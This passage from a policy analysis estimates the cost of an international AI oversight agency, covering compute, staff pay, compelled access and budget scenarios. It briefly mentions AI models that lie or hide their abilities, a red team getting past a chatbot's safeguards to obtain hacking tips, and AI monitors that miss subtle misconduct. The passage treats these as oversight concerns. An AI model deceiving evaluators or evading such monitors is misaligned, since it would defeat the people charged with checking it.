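Gan assumed this in the model and didn't test it. The assumption seems plausible for research that has to keep up with each new model, but too pessimistic for a general method of detecting deception, which would still work when chip sales rose. Gan also finds that safety research is worth more early on, because early findings reduce the danger from then on. By that reasoning, an agency with a fixed ten-year budget should spend more of it in the early years.

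The difference between an amount and a share matters for voluntary promises too. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. If its total compute doubled each year, that fixed amount would equal 10% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after four. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the research less than a year after the pledge.

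### The price of staying a year behind

Training frontier models is the most expensive way for an agency to understand them. The agency needn't match the leading developer, since a model six months or a year behind may be close enough to study. The cost of staying a fixed time behind depends on two rates.

Let g be the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year, and let C be the compute that the leading model needs today. The model that led L years ago then needed C × g^(−L). Training methods have improved since, so the same capability now takes less compute. If the requirement falls k-fold a year, the follower needs only C × g^(−L) × k^(−L). Dividing by C gives the follower's share of frontier compute:

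Share = (g × k)^(−L)

Suppose g is 5 and k is 3. A follower one year behind needs a fifteenth of frontier compute, or about 7%. If it is six months behind, it needs 1/√15, or about 26%.

The last column of the table applies the formula to Anthropic's $11.9 billion annual spending on compute for training, research and internal use, assuming that the agency pays the same price for compute. The other columns show how much the result depends on k.

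| Distance behind | Share if k = 2 | Share if k = 3 | Share if k = 10 | Yearly cost if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 51% | 38% | $6.0 billion |
| 6 months | 32% | 26% | 14% | $3.1 billion |
| 1 year | 10% | 7% | 2% | $0.8 billion |
| 2 years | 1% | 0.4% | 0.04% | $53 million |

If AISI spent its entire budget on training, it would be about 22 months behind.

Nobody knows k precisely. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which makes k about 3.2. Those estimates are now old, and the rate may differ between tasks such as writing software and answering questions about biology. Developers also keep their best methods secret, so a follower may not benefit from all of the leader's progress.

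If g and k stay constant, a follower that stays a fixed distance behind the leader spends a constant share of what the leader spends, so the elasticity is 1. If Anthropic's spending grew tenfold, an agency that had been staying a year behind it for $0.8 billion would have to pay about $8 billion.

An independent laboratory could keep its budget fixed and let the gap with the leader widen. If the leader's spending is multiplied by x each year, the gap grows by ln x ÷ ln(g × k) years per year. Anthropic's compute bill grew about 4.3-fold in a year. At that rate, with g × k at 15, the laboratory would fall behind by a further ln 4.3 ÷ ln 15, or about 0.54 years (six and a half months), every year. If it started six months behind, it would be more than a year behind after one year and about nineteen months behind after two.

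The formula covers only the compute for the training run, but a developer also runs many experiments to find out what will work, and some of them fail. The $11.9 billion includes those experiments, but also the compute that Anthropic's staff use to write code, which an agency might not need in the same proportion. A follower could skip experiments whose results were already public, but it would still have to pay for data, security against model theft, and staff whom developers also want to hire. Training takes months, so to stay six months behind, a follower would have to start its run soon after the leader released a model, or even before.

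An agency that spent $0.8 billion a year to stay twelve months behind the frontier might end up with a model that is worse at hacking than one anyone can download for free. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

An agency that trained its own model would know exactly how it was trained and could change the training method to study the effects. Developers seldom publish all the data used to train an open model, and they may stop releasing their best models. But an agency could get much of the training experience it needs by training small models or further training an open one, without trying to keep up with the frontier.

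### Access instead of ownership

Compelled access would let the agency study the newest models without paying to train any. The law could give its scientists the right to use an unreleased model with its safeguards off, train a copy further, examine versions saved during training, read the records of past experiments and question the people who ran them. It could also reserve some of the developer's chips for the agency's work. One per cent of the compute Anthropic devotes to training, research and internal use would be worth about $119 million a year, more than AISI's budget.

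An amount set as a percentage also grows with the industry without a new vote by the legislature. The total cost would still rise in proportion to the developer's spending, but the agency's budget would mainly pay for researchers.

A developer that loses chips to safety research can take them from customers, which makes its service worse now, or from the teams that build more capable models, which delays the next one. Gan compares the two options by the total services that customers would lose. One developer spent at least 73% of its 2026 compute budget on things other than serving paying customers, and on those figures Gan finds that customers lose less if the developer slows its work on capabilities. The result comes from a scenario with assumed risks, but it suggests that a small claim on a developer's research chips needn't reduce its customers' service much.

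If a law only required developers to spend a percentage on safety, they could meet the quota by relabelling ordinary research. A cloud provider can tell whether chips are training a model or answering customers, but safety research is harder to distinguish from work that makes models more capable, and some experiments serve both purposes. Developers couldn't relabel research this way if the agency's own scientists chose and ran the experiments.

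Critics of this approach object that the regulator sees only what the developer shows it, as the IAEA did at Tuwaitha. Larch could supply Larch 4 while hiding a more capable model it uses internally. It could also describe its experiments selectively, or supply a version of the model specially prepared to behave well. The agency's scientists would also have to know what to ask for. If Larch has discovered a new training method, they may never think to request the file that describes it.

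Access means little if Larch chooses what the agency may see. Its scientists should be able to pick saved versions of the model at random, search the company's records themselves and talk privately to any employee. They can check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. Large penalties for concealment and protection for employees who report it would also help. Anthropic's voluntary agreement with METR provides only some of these safeguards.

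Training its own models wouldn't fully solve the agency's problem either. It would give the agency the kind of knowledge the consultants wanted in 1946, which makes access more useful but doesn't replace it. If the agency discovered that a certain method produced models that lie, it would know to look for that method at Larch, but it would still need access to find out whether Larch was using it.

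This suggests employing inspectors who also do research. Barnard and colleagues made a similar proposal, in which their agency's scientists would visit the laboratories it licensed partly as colleagues and partly as inspectors. Someone who spent last month trying to make a small model hide its abilities will probably ask Larch's engineers better questions than someone who has only read about such work.

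### A shared laboratory

Under several proposals, governments would jointly fund an international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics centre near Geneva. Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together and give them compute and access to advanced models to work on making AI safer. Other versions of the laboratory would build frontier models themselves.

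Wallsten contrasts his $12 million institute with CERN-style plans for billions in shared infrastructure. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres and compared the project to a CERN for AI. The fund would pay for chips and buildings that companies could also use, so its size is weak evidence of how much money a safety laboratory needs.

A shared laboratory that stayed six months behind Anthropic would need $3.1 billion a year, or an average of $155 million from each of twenty member countries. Sharing the cost makes it affordable for each member but doesn't change how much it rises with industry spending. If the laboratory's budget had to grow more than fourfold every year, its members would soon be as reluctant to pay as any single country funding it alone.

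CERN's members contribute a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, and its largest collider has stayed at the front of its field for well over a decade because no company is building a bigger one for profit. A shared AI laboratory, by contrast, would compete with firms whose customers and investors pay for the next generation of models.

A laboratory that did only safety research could avoid this race, but Ho and colleagues identify two problems. Developers might not give it adequate access to their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do more good. A law compelling access would largely solve the first problem in countries that passed one, although a government might refuse to let foreign scientists study a model it regarded as a military asset. The second problem is harder to judge, because a researcher who leaves Larch can no longer fix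 its next model from the inside but can publish findings that Larch would have kept private.

A laboratory that built frontier models would also add one more set of weights that could be stolen and one more group with a reason to move quickly. It would have to judge the safety of its own models as well as everyone else's. American officials faced a similar conflict while preparing for the IAEA in the 1950s. Fischer quotes the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission on the dilemma that success in promoting atomic energy tended to undermine control of it. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power at home until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it couldn't do both jobs properly.

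### How nuclear regulators do research

The NRC, the regulator created by that split, has its own research office but builds no power stations. Its researchers develop computer simulations of accidents and pay national laboratories to test fuel and materials. The NRC can then check an applicant's claim that a reactor would stay cool after a pipe broke without relying entirely on the applicant's calculations.

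France kept its nuclear safety experts in a separate institute, the IRSN, until the government merged it with the regulator at the start of 2025. The IRSN employed roughly 1,700 people, about three times as many as the regulator it advised. A regulator that builds no reactors can evidently still need more scientists than inspectors and officials. The scientists' workload depends mostly on the number of reactor designs and unanswered safety questions, so it wouldn't double if a new power station cost twice as much as planned.

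Nuclear regulators also share expensive equipment. From 1958 until 2018, organisations from about twenty countries took part in research at a test reactor in Halden, Norway, which none of them had to pay for alone. In a looser arrangement, governments have supported the IAEA's inspectors since 1977 through national programmes, of which 24 are now active, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. These programmes provide money, experts and places to test equipment. This saves the IAEA the cost of a large laboratory, but its members decide what to lend.

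These laboratories look cheap partly because governments had already paid for the nuclear weapons and energy programmes that trained the specialists and built many of the test facilities. In AI, private companies have paid for most of the equivalent work and don't have to share it.

Nuclear researchers can learn a great deal from small tests because a few fuel rods in a test reactor fail for much the same physical reasons as the thousands in a power station. AI researchers can't yet assume that a small language model will deceive its testers in the same way as a large one, or at all. An AI regulator's laboratory could do much of its work on small and open models, but would need regular time on full-sized frontier models to check whether the results still held.

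## Staff pay and expertise

A regulator's laboratory needs scientists who could also work for Anthropic or OpenAI, which pay several times as much as governments do. So the regulator's pay per head may have to keep up with a developer's, even if its total budget can stay far below. A function costs roughly the number of staff multiplied by the cost of each, so the elasticities of the two add up. If inspection needs 6% more people when the industry grows by 10%, and has to pay each of them 2% more, its cost rises by about 8%.

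### What specialists earn

TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in its latest quarter, or $322,000 each. This includes bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and shares, with shares making up nearly two thirds of the total. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that share awards alone averaged $1.5 million per OpenAI employee in 2025.

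The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*. Nearly half of the top salary is an allowance that AISI adds to base pay of £74,605. Only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

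| Employer | What the figure covers | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Average share awards, without salary | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic, latest quarter times four | Average cost of pay, shares and benefits | $1.29 million |
| Anthropic, latest quarter times four | The same without shares | $460,000 |
| AISI, top technical level | Salary | $195,000 |
| AISI, lowest technical level advertised | Salary | $87,000–101,000 |
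| United Nations, grade P-2 (junior professional) | Pensionable remuneration | $127,000–172,000 |

The UN figures come from the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which regulates pay across most of the UN system. Pensionable remuneration is the amount used to calculate pension contributions, so it differs from take-home pay. The developers' averages cover everyone from researchers to sales staff, so a sought-after researcher probably costs much more than the average.

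Pay per employee at Anthropic seems to have risen more slowly than spending on compute. The personnel bill grew 3.5-fold in a year and the workforce 2.7-fold, so the average employee cost about 30% more. The nine-month compute bill grew 4.3-fold, so the elasticity of pay per employee with respect to compute spending was about 0.18.

That figure is probably too low, because Anthropic could not count one large class of share awards as an expense until it sold shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts the uncounted cost of these awards at $23.7 billion, which the company expects to recognise over an average of 2.1 years. Spread evenly over that period, the awards would add about $2.1 million a year per employee. Adding them to the 2026 figure alone raises the elasticity to about 0.85, which is probably too high if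 the 2025 figure left out similar awards. Even at 0.85, pay would have grown more slowly than compute.

Developers can pay this much partly because investors bear the cost of the shares. At the end of June 2026, outstanding options to buy Anthropic shares had an average exercise price of $2.89 and a paper value of $98.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. An agency has no shares to offer, so it would have to match them in cash. A fall in the stock market might also make recruitment much easier for the agency, even if its own pay stayed the same.

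### The price of 300 specialists

Suppose an international agency employs 300 specialists at $200,000 each. Raising their pay to $1 million would cost:

300 × ($1,000,000 − $200,000) = $240 million a year

Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure in a little over two days in the third quarter of 2026. But it is nearly three times AISI's annual budget and about half the IAEA's regular budget. A rich government could afford it, while the IAEA's members refused to raise the agency's budget even in line with inflation.

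The agency could pay $1 million each to only the 30 people with the scarcest skills, which would cost $24 million more than paying them $200,000 each. Inspectors who count chips don't need to know how to train a frontier model. But the agency would have to decide whose skills were scarce, and specialists who just missed the cutoff might resent earning a fifth as much as colleagues who made it.

### How the UN sets pay

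UN pay rules would make such salaries almost impossible. Under the Noblemaire principle, described in UNDP's *Salary Surveys*, the UN should be able to recruit from all its member states, including those with the highest pay. It therefore bases professional salaries on the best-paid national civil service, currently the US federal one. *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage*, from FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, says UN pay must stay between 110% and 120% of US federal pay. The International Civil Service Commission adjusts salaries if the figure falls to 113% or rises to 117%, to keep it near 115%.

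In 2025 the ICSC checked whether any other country's civil service now paid more than that of the United States. After adjusting for living costs and exchange rates, it found that cash pay was lower than in the US civil service by 25.6% in Austria, 28.0% in France, 30.0% in Germany and 36.4% in the Netherlands. It kept the United States as the benchmark for UN salaries. This method doesn't take into account what AI companies pay, so UN salaries could stay the same even if Anthropic's doubled.

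The IAEA, the CTBTO and ICAO belong to this common pay system. Other international bodies set their own pay. CERN's member states decide its salaries through its council, and the board of the Bank for International Settlements sets pay there after considering what comparable employers pay. The World Bank and the OECD are also outside the system. The ICSC found that net pay was 30.2% higher at the World Bank than at the UN, and 26.0% higher at the OECD.

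So leaving the UN system might not raise pay enough. Adding the World Bank's pay advantage to a $200,000 salary would bring it to about $260,000, still far below the cost of the average Anthropic employee. An AI agency would need a founding treaty that let it set pay by profession, and members willing to fund the higher salaries.

Changing the UN rules would take time. Some UN organisations told the ICSC that they struggled to attract enough applicants from a range of countries. The General Assembly has asked for a study of the 115% midpoint, including its effect on recruitment, according to FICSA's *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System*. The ICSC finished a separate review of the wider pay package in July 2026, after several years. FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) gives July 2027 as the earliest date for any changes. By comparison,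 Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in under two years.

### The SEC's pay rise

The American SEC is the best-documented case of a regulator moving off ordinary civil-service pay. GAO reported that about a third of its staff, more than 1,000 people, left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners reached 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar government jobs, and 280 posts were empty in 2001. The SEC had already tried recruitment bonuses and retention allowances.

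In January 2002 a law let the SEC raise pay to the level of federal bank examiners, who earned considerably more than the normal civil-service scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*. A later note to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) records that staff turnover fell to 7.5% in the 2005 fiscal year. If turnover stayed at that rate, the average employee would stay for about 13 years, compared with fewer than seven at the earlier rate, and half as many of the staff would be newcomers at any time.

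The pay rise probably helped reduce turnover, but it is hard to say how much. GAO also credits a large budget increase, faster hiring procedures and new programmes to retain staff. The technology boom had also ended, so law firms and investment banks were competing less for the same people. A stronger study would compare the SEC with regulators whose pay didn't change over those years. Employees were more satisfied with their pay in a 2004 GAO survey, which supports the link but doesn't measure the effect on turnover.

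Lower turnover also does not establish that the SEC became a better regulator. In 2006, four years after the new pay law, it opened an investigation into Bernard Madoff but failed to discover his enormous fraud.

The SEC's experience is some evidence that regulators don't need to match industry pay. Congress matched the agency's salaries to those of other regulators, not to Wall Street's, and turnover still halved. But the private sector pays AI specialists so much more than governments do that a modest raise might have less effect.

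Congress also wanted financial regulators to keep their pay comparable so that they wouldn't compete for the same employees, as GAO explained in 2007. An international AI agency could cause that problem. If it offered $1 million, it would tempt AISI's staff far more than Anthropic's, and it might fill its posts by hiring away much of the staff of national agencies.

### Cheaper ways to get experts

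AISI relies heavily on people who accept a pay cut. Many of its roughly 100 employees gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times. The team found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, so a small staff on public salaries can do demanding work. The newspaper reports that recruitment is already a challenge, and the next 200 recruits might be harder to persuade.

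Hiring quickly helps AISI compete for AI specialists. They often expect to start work within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates appointments to the British civil service, let AISI hire some specialists for fixed periods without an open competition. In return, AISI had to interview them several times and report on how it used the exemption. Hiring faster costs much less than matching industry pay, although closed recruitment makes it easier to hire friends.

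Short terms create a conflict of interest, because a reviewer who expects to join Larch Systems in a year has a reason not to annoy it. The agency could ban its former staff from working for developers for a year, but it would probably have to pay them during that time. If 300 specialists each stay for two years, 150 leave every year. Paying them for the extra year would cost $30 million annually at $200,000 each, or $150 million if the agency has to match a developer's $1 million salary. Two-year terms also mean annual turnover of 50%, more than three times the rate that SEC officials called a crisis.

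Recruits can lose more by giving up shares than by taking a lower salary. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, about 225-fold, though earlier investors gained less than that because later funding diluted their stakes. Requiring staff to sell their shares removes an obvious conflict of interest but deters many of the people who know most about frontier models.

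Secondment avoids the pay gap because the expert's employer keeps paying the salary, as governments and firms do when they lend people to standards bodies. AISI also takes secondees. An engineer on loan from Larch can't review Larch 4. Letting her review a rival's model may be worse, since she would return to Larch knowing the rival's secrets. With only about five frontier developers, these conflicts leave her little to do except general research. Secondees from universities or intelligence agencies have fewer such conflicts but are less likely to have trained a frontier model.

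AISI also attracts staff with the work itself, as the consultants of 1946 would have expected. AI Security Institute's *Careers* advertises early access to unreleased models, plenty of compute, freedom to publish and influence over government policy. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to the models, so staff who enjoy the work have a reason to avoid quarrels that might end that access. A legal right of access would largely remove this conflict of interest.

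A sense of mission can also wear people out. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report from September 2026, says that several AISI employees went on sick leave because of stress, which it attributes to fears about the technology and a punishing schedule of tests. A former employee told the Financial Times that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a toxic culture. The report relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no turnover figures, but an agency that hires devoted people to save on salaries may lose them to exhaustion.

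Outside contractors can pay market salaries, and an agency can hire them for a few busy weeks. The best ones often want work from developers too, which gives them a reason to go easy on them. Contractors also take much of what they learn with them when they leave, and the agency still needs its own experts to judge whether the work was good.

### Fewer reviewers with better tools

AI may reduce the number of experts an agency needs. AISI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips, according to The New York Times. The team uses software that sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, more than four people could plausibly type by hand in that time.

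Reading transcripts is where the saving could be largest. At $500 an hour, the 5,000 hours that specialists need to read 30,000 transcripts would cost $2.5 million. Suppose instead that an AI model reads them all, at 10,000 tokens per transcript and $10 per million tokens, and flags 1% for a person to check:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| AI reads 30,000 transcripts | $3,000 |
| Specialists check 300 of them | $25,000 |
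| Total | $28,000 |

In this example, most of the salary cost disappears and little is added for compute. But the result depends on the AI's judgement, which was a weakness in the Hugging Face investigation. If the model fails to flag a subtle form of misconduct, specialists won't see it unless they also read some unflagged transcripts.

Compute matters more when the agency is searching for an attack. At the same price per token, a million prompts of 5,000 tokens each would cost $50,000. If none succeeds, the agency can try another million, so its bill depends on how thorough it wants to be.

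Developers' tools also create more for the agency to check. Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The figure is the company's own, from a document meant to sell shares, and more code isn't necessarily more useful work. But an inspector who had to check a fixed share of even one such engineer's code would have 45 times as much to check, so a tool that made her ten times as fast wouldn't let her keep up.

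An agency that relies on AI also needs a supplier. In October 2026 the British government set aside £100 million for a laboratory to protect against biological threats, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic pledged another £200 million in credits for their own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The laboratory isn't a regulator, but a regulator that accepted such credits would depend on the companies it was judging. A developer's model might also share the blind spots of the model under review. The regulator could use a competitor's model or run an open one on its own chips, but the public would then pay for the compute.

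## Sizing an international AI agency

An international agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. In the autumn of 2026, several leaders called for such an agency without saying what it should cost. The cost depends mainly on which of the six functions it performs, and the proposals leave much of that unspecified.

### What leaders and scholars have proposed

In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

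Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore signed the declaration, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that India did not sign either, and that the British prime minister would rather develop standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The missing American and Chinese signatures matter most because nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries.

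"Verification" could mean anything from reading company reports to rerunning training. Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to the Turkish news site Anews. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb also prefers such an agency within the UN, but left its form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN.

France launched its own initiative, the Paris Call, on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French group CeSIA says the initiative lacks enforcement power. President Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments could impose that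 condition without paying for a large agency, but somebody would still have to check that the shutdown mechanisms work.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wants the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these measures into practice (Noroeste, *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*).

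The summit's organisers weren't seeking a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A UN official told the summit that rich countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund to build countries' capacity, but WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) gives no amount for it.

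The most detailed design is older. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would set safeguard standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and access to AI. It would grow in five phases:

1. National institutes such as AISI evaluate frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and test models together.
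3. Governments agree on safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency checks compliance, at first by comparing company publications with the rules and later by remote monitoring of chips.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten companies, each training a frontier model once or twice a year. So few companies and models would keep many of the agency's costs down, but he doesn't estimate what the agency would cost.

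| Function | Norwegian and Finnish initiative | Guterres's framework | Belfield's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Governments meet when models cross thresholds | Shared safety and transparency requirements | Mostly left to national law |
| Standard-setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluation | National institutes at first |
| Inspection | Possibly, as "verification" | Not mentioned | Yes, in the last phase |
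| Monitoring | Possibly, as "verification" | "Oversight", undefined | Yes |
| Frontier research | No | No | Promotes research but trains no models |
| Budget | None | None | None |

### Pricing an agency by comparison

In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) collected the budgets of 20 international organisations, sorted the organisations into six groups by what they do, and used each group to estimate what an AI body with the same job would cost.

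| Job | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1–10 billion |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, at the cheap end, reviews climate science on about $10 million a year with the help of unpaid experts. The International Space Station costs its members $3 billion. Curl adjusts for differences between these bodies and an AI agency. He notes, for example, that AI reports would need updating far more often than climate reports, so an AI panel would probably have to pay its experts.

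The method is quick and indicates how much governments have been willing to pay for international bodies. But members may pay much less than the work needs. ICAO received little more than half of what it said its plans would cost. A comparison based on its budget would understate the cost of the work because its members were reluctant to pay. The sample also leaves out bodies that governments declined to fund at all.

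Even recent budgets are easy to misread. Curl compares AISI's £100 million with the $10 million budget of its American counterpart, but the London think tank Chatham House says Britain committed the £100 million over two years.

A larger problem is that the ranges don't depend on any cost driver. The top of each range is ten times the bottom, and the method doesn't show where in a range an agency would fall, or whether it would still fit after the industry grew tenfold. The range for enforcing standards covers both a body that reads safety reports and one with inspectors at every large data centre.

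Curl calls existing budgets imperfect proxies. He also argues that politics would often be a greater obstacle than money, because a country that can already join a few allies in imposing export controls on chips has little reason to defer to an international agency. Chatham House says that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

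### A budget built from the work

The alternative is to add up the cost of the agency's work, using the drivers and unit costs from the earlier sections. This example assumes five developers that each spend $25 billion a year on compute, so the industry spends $125 billion in total. The $25 billion figure is Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026, scaled to a full year.

The example covers three agencies. The review agency writes rules, sets standards and reviews models. The inspection agency does the same and also inspects sites and monitors training. The research agency does all of this and trains its own models one year behind the frontier. Employees cost $350,000 each including overheads, the Institute for Progress's figure for CAISI, unless the table gives another rate.

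| Item | Calculation | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 2 rules × 10 staff-years | Both numbers assumed | $7 million |
| Standards | 20 topics × 6 staff-years | Assumes independent, paid experts | $42 million |
| Model reviews | 15 models × $3.8 million | Number assumed; FDA's average for a novel drug | $57 million |
| Human baselines for tests | 5 tests × $720,000 | Number and price assumed | $4 million |
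| Leadership, lawyers, languages | Fixed | Guess | $20 million |
| **Review agency** | | | **$130 million** |
| Site inspection | 100 sites × 2 inspectors | Sites estimated from capital spending | $70 million |
| Supervision teams | 5 developers × $6.8 million | ECB's average for a large banking group | $34 million |
| Chip registry | 13 million chips × $10 ÷ 5 years | Price and lifetime assumed | $26 million |
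| Rerunning training | 5 runs × $31 million | 59 random stretches of each $10 billion run; prices assumed | $154 million |
| **Inspection agency** | | | **$414 million** |
| Researchers | 300 × $1 million | Number and pay assumed | $300 million |
| Own frontier models | $11.9 billion ÷ 15 | Lag formula, with assumed growth rates | $793 million |
| **Research agency** | | | **$1,507 million** |

The review agency would cost a little more than AISI, assuming AISI spreads its new money evenly. The inspection agency would cost somewhat less than the IAEA's regular budget. Both fit within Curl's range for enforcing standards, although the inspection agency would cost more than three times as much as the review agency. The research agency falls near the bottom of his range for joint research.

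The totals depend on uncertain assumptions. The $10 billion training run is probably too large, since it would take most of Anthropic's annual spending on compute for training, research and internal use. The estimate of staff for rule-making may be too low for a body that needs agreement from dozens of governments. With ten developers of this size, the upper end of Belfield's range, the extra reviews, supervision and reruns alone would raise the inspection agency's cost to $659 million.

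### When the industry grows tenfold

Now suppose industry spending rises to $1.25 trillion while the number of developers and models stays the same. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Item | Before | After | Assumed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 7 | 7 | None |
| Standards | 42 | 84 | Texts last half as long |
| Model reviews | 57 | 57 | None |
| Human baselines for tests | 4 | 36 | Tasks are ten times as long |
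| Leadership, lawyers, languages | 20 | 20 | None |
| **Review agency** | **130** | **204** | |
| Site inspection | 70 | 368 | Twice as many sites, each five times as large |
| Supervision teams | 34 | 135 | Each developer is ten times as large |
| Chip registry | 26 | 260 | Ten times as many chips |
| Rerunning training | 154 | 864 | Runs cost ten times as much; models are 3.2 times as large |
| **Inspection agency** | **414** | **1,831** | |
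| Researchers | 300 | 300 | None |
| Own frontier models | 793 | 7,933 | Same distance behind the frontier |
| **Research agency** | **1,507** | **10,064** | |

For sites and supervision teams, the table uses the banking study's elasticity of 0.6.

The review agency's budget grows by 57%, an elasticity of about 0.2. The elasticity is 0.65 for the inspection agency and 0.82 for the research agency. The cost of rules and model reviews doesn't change. Reruns account for half of the increase in the inspection agency's budget, and the research agency's own models account for more than four fifths of the increase in its budget. The inspection agency now costs more than three times the top of Curl's range, although its mandate hasn't changed.

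The table leaves out pay rises. If pay per employee rose with an elasticity of 0.18, the low estimate from Anthropic's accounts, each employee would cost about 50% more after the industry had grown tenfold. This would add roughly $500 million to the research agency's $10 billion and raise the review agency's costs by a larger proportion, because that agency spends almost all its money on staff.

The figures also suggest that Belfield's phases could make the agency harder to fund. The IAEA didn't have its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding, and he expects data centre inspections to be a similarly distant goal. If governments set up a review agency now and added inspection and monitoring only after the industry had grown tenfold, its budget would have to rise from about $200 million to $1.8 billion. Members would probably find that harder to accept than a larger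 budget at the start.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table varies one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the cost, in millions of dollars, before and after the industry grows tenfold.

| Change | Inspection agency | Research agency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 414 → 1,831 | 1,507 → 10,064 |
| Inspectors spend 12 random weeks a year at each site | 362 → 1,555 | 1,455 → 9,788 |
| Growth produces 1,000 sites of today's size | 414 → 2,163 | 1,507 → 10,396 |
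| Agency reruns 1% of all training | 760 → 5,967 | 1,853 → 14,200 |
| Own models are six months behind | No change | 3,787 → 32,857 |
| Own models are two years behind | No change | 767 → 2,660 |
| Developers supply the compute and storage | 260 → 967 | 560 → 1,267 |

If growth produced 1,000 sites instead of 200 larger ones, the inspection agency would cost only 18% more, because the larger sites would also have needed extra inspectors. Inspectors are a modest part of the cost, though politicians may argue about them most because they are the most visible intrusion.

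The share of training that the agency reruns affects its cost much more. In the original budget, the 59 stretches cover about 0.15% of each run. Raising this to a fixed 1% nearly doubles the inspection agency's cost today and more than triples it after the industry grows. The agency would be more likely to catch small changes to a run, but it would still miss a single tampered stretch 99 times out of 100.

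The research agency's cost depends mostly on how far behind the frontier it operates. Today, a laboratory two years behind would cost less in compute than the agency's model reviews. After tenfold growth, a laboratory only six months behind would need over $30 billion a year, which governments seem unlikely to pay for oversight. They would have to accept an older model or give the agency's scientists access to the developers' models.

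If developers had to supply the compute and storage, the elasticity of the research agency's budget would fall from 0.82 to 0.35, though the total cost to society would be the same. A developer would resist training a model for an agency that might share what it learned with other countries, so a right to experiment on existing models seems more realistic. Curl writes that researchers who study risks usually need only enough compute to test and adjust existing models. He notes that the Allen Institute for AI produces advanced research while spending about $30 million a year on compute.

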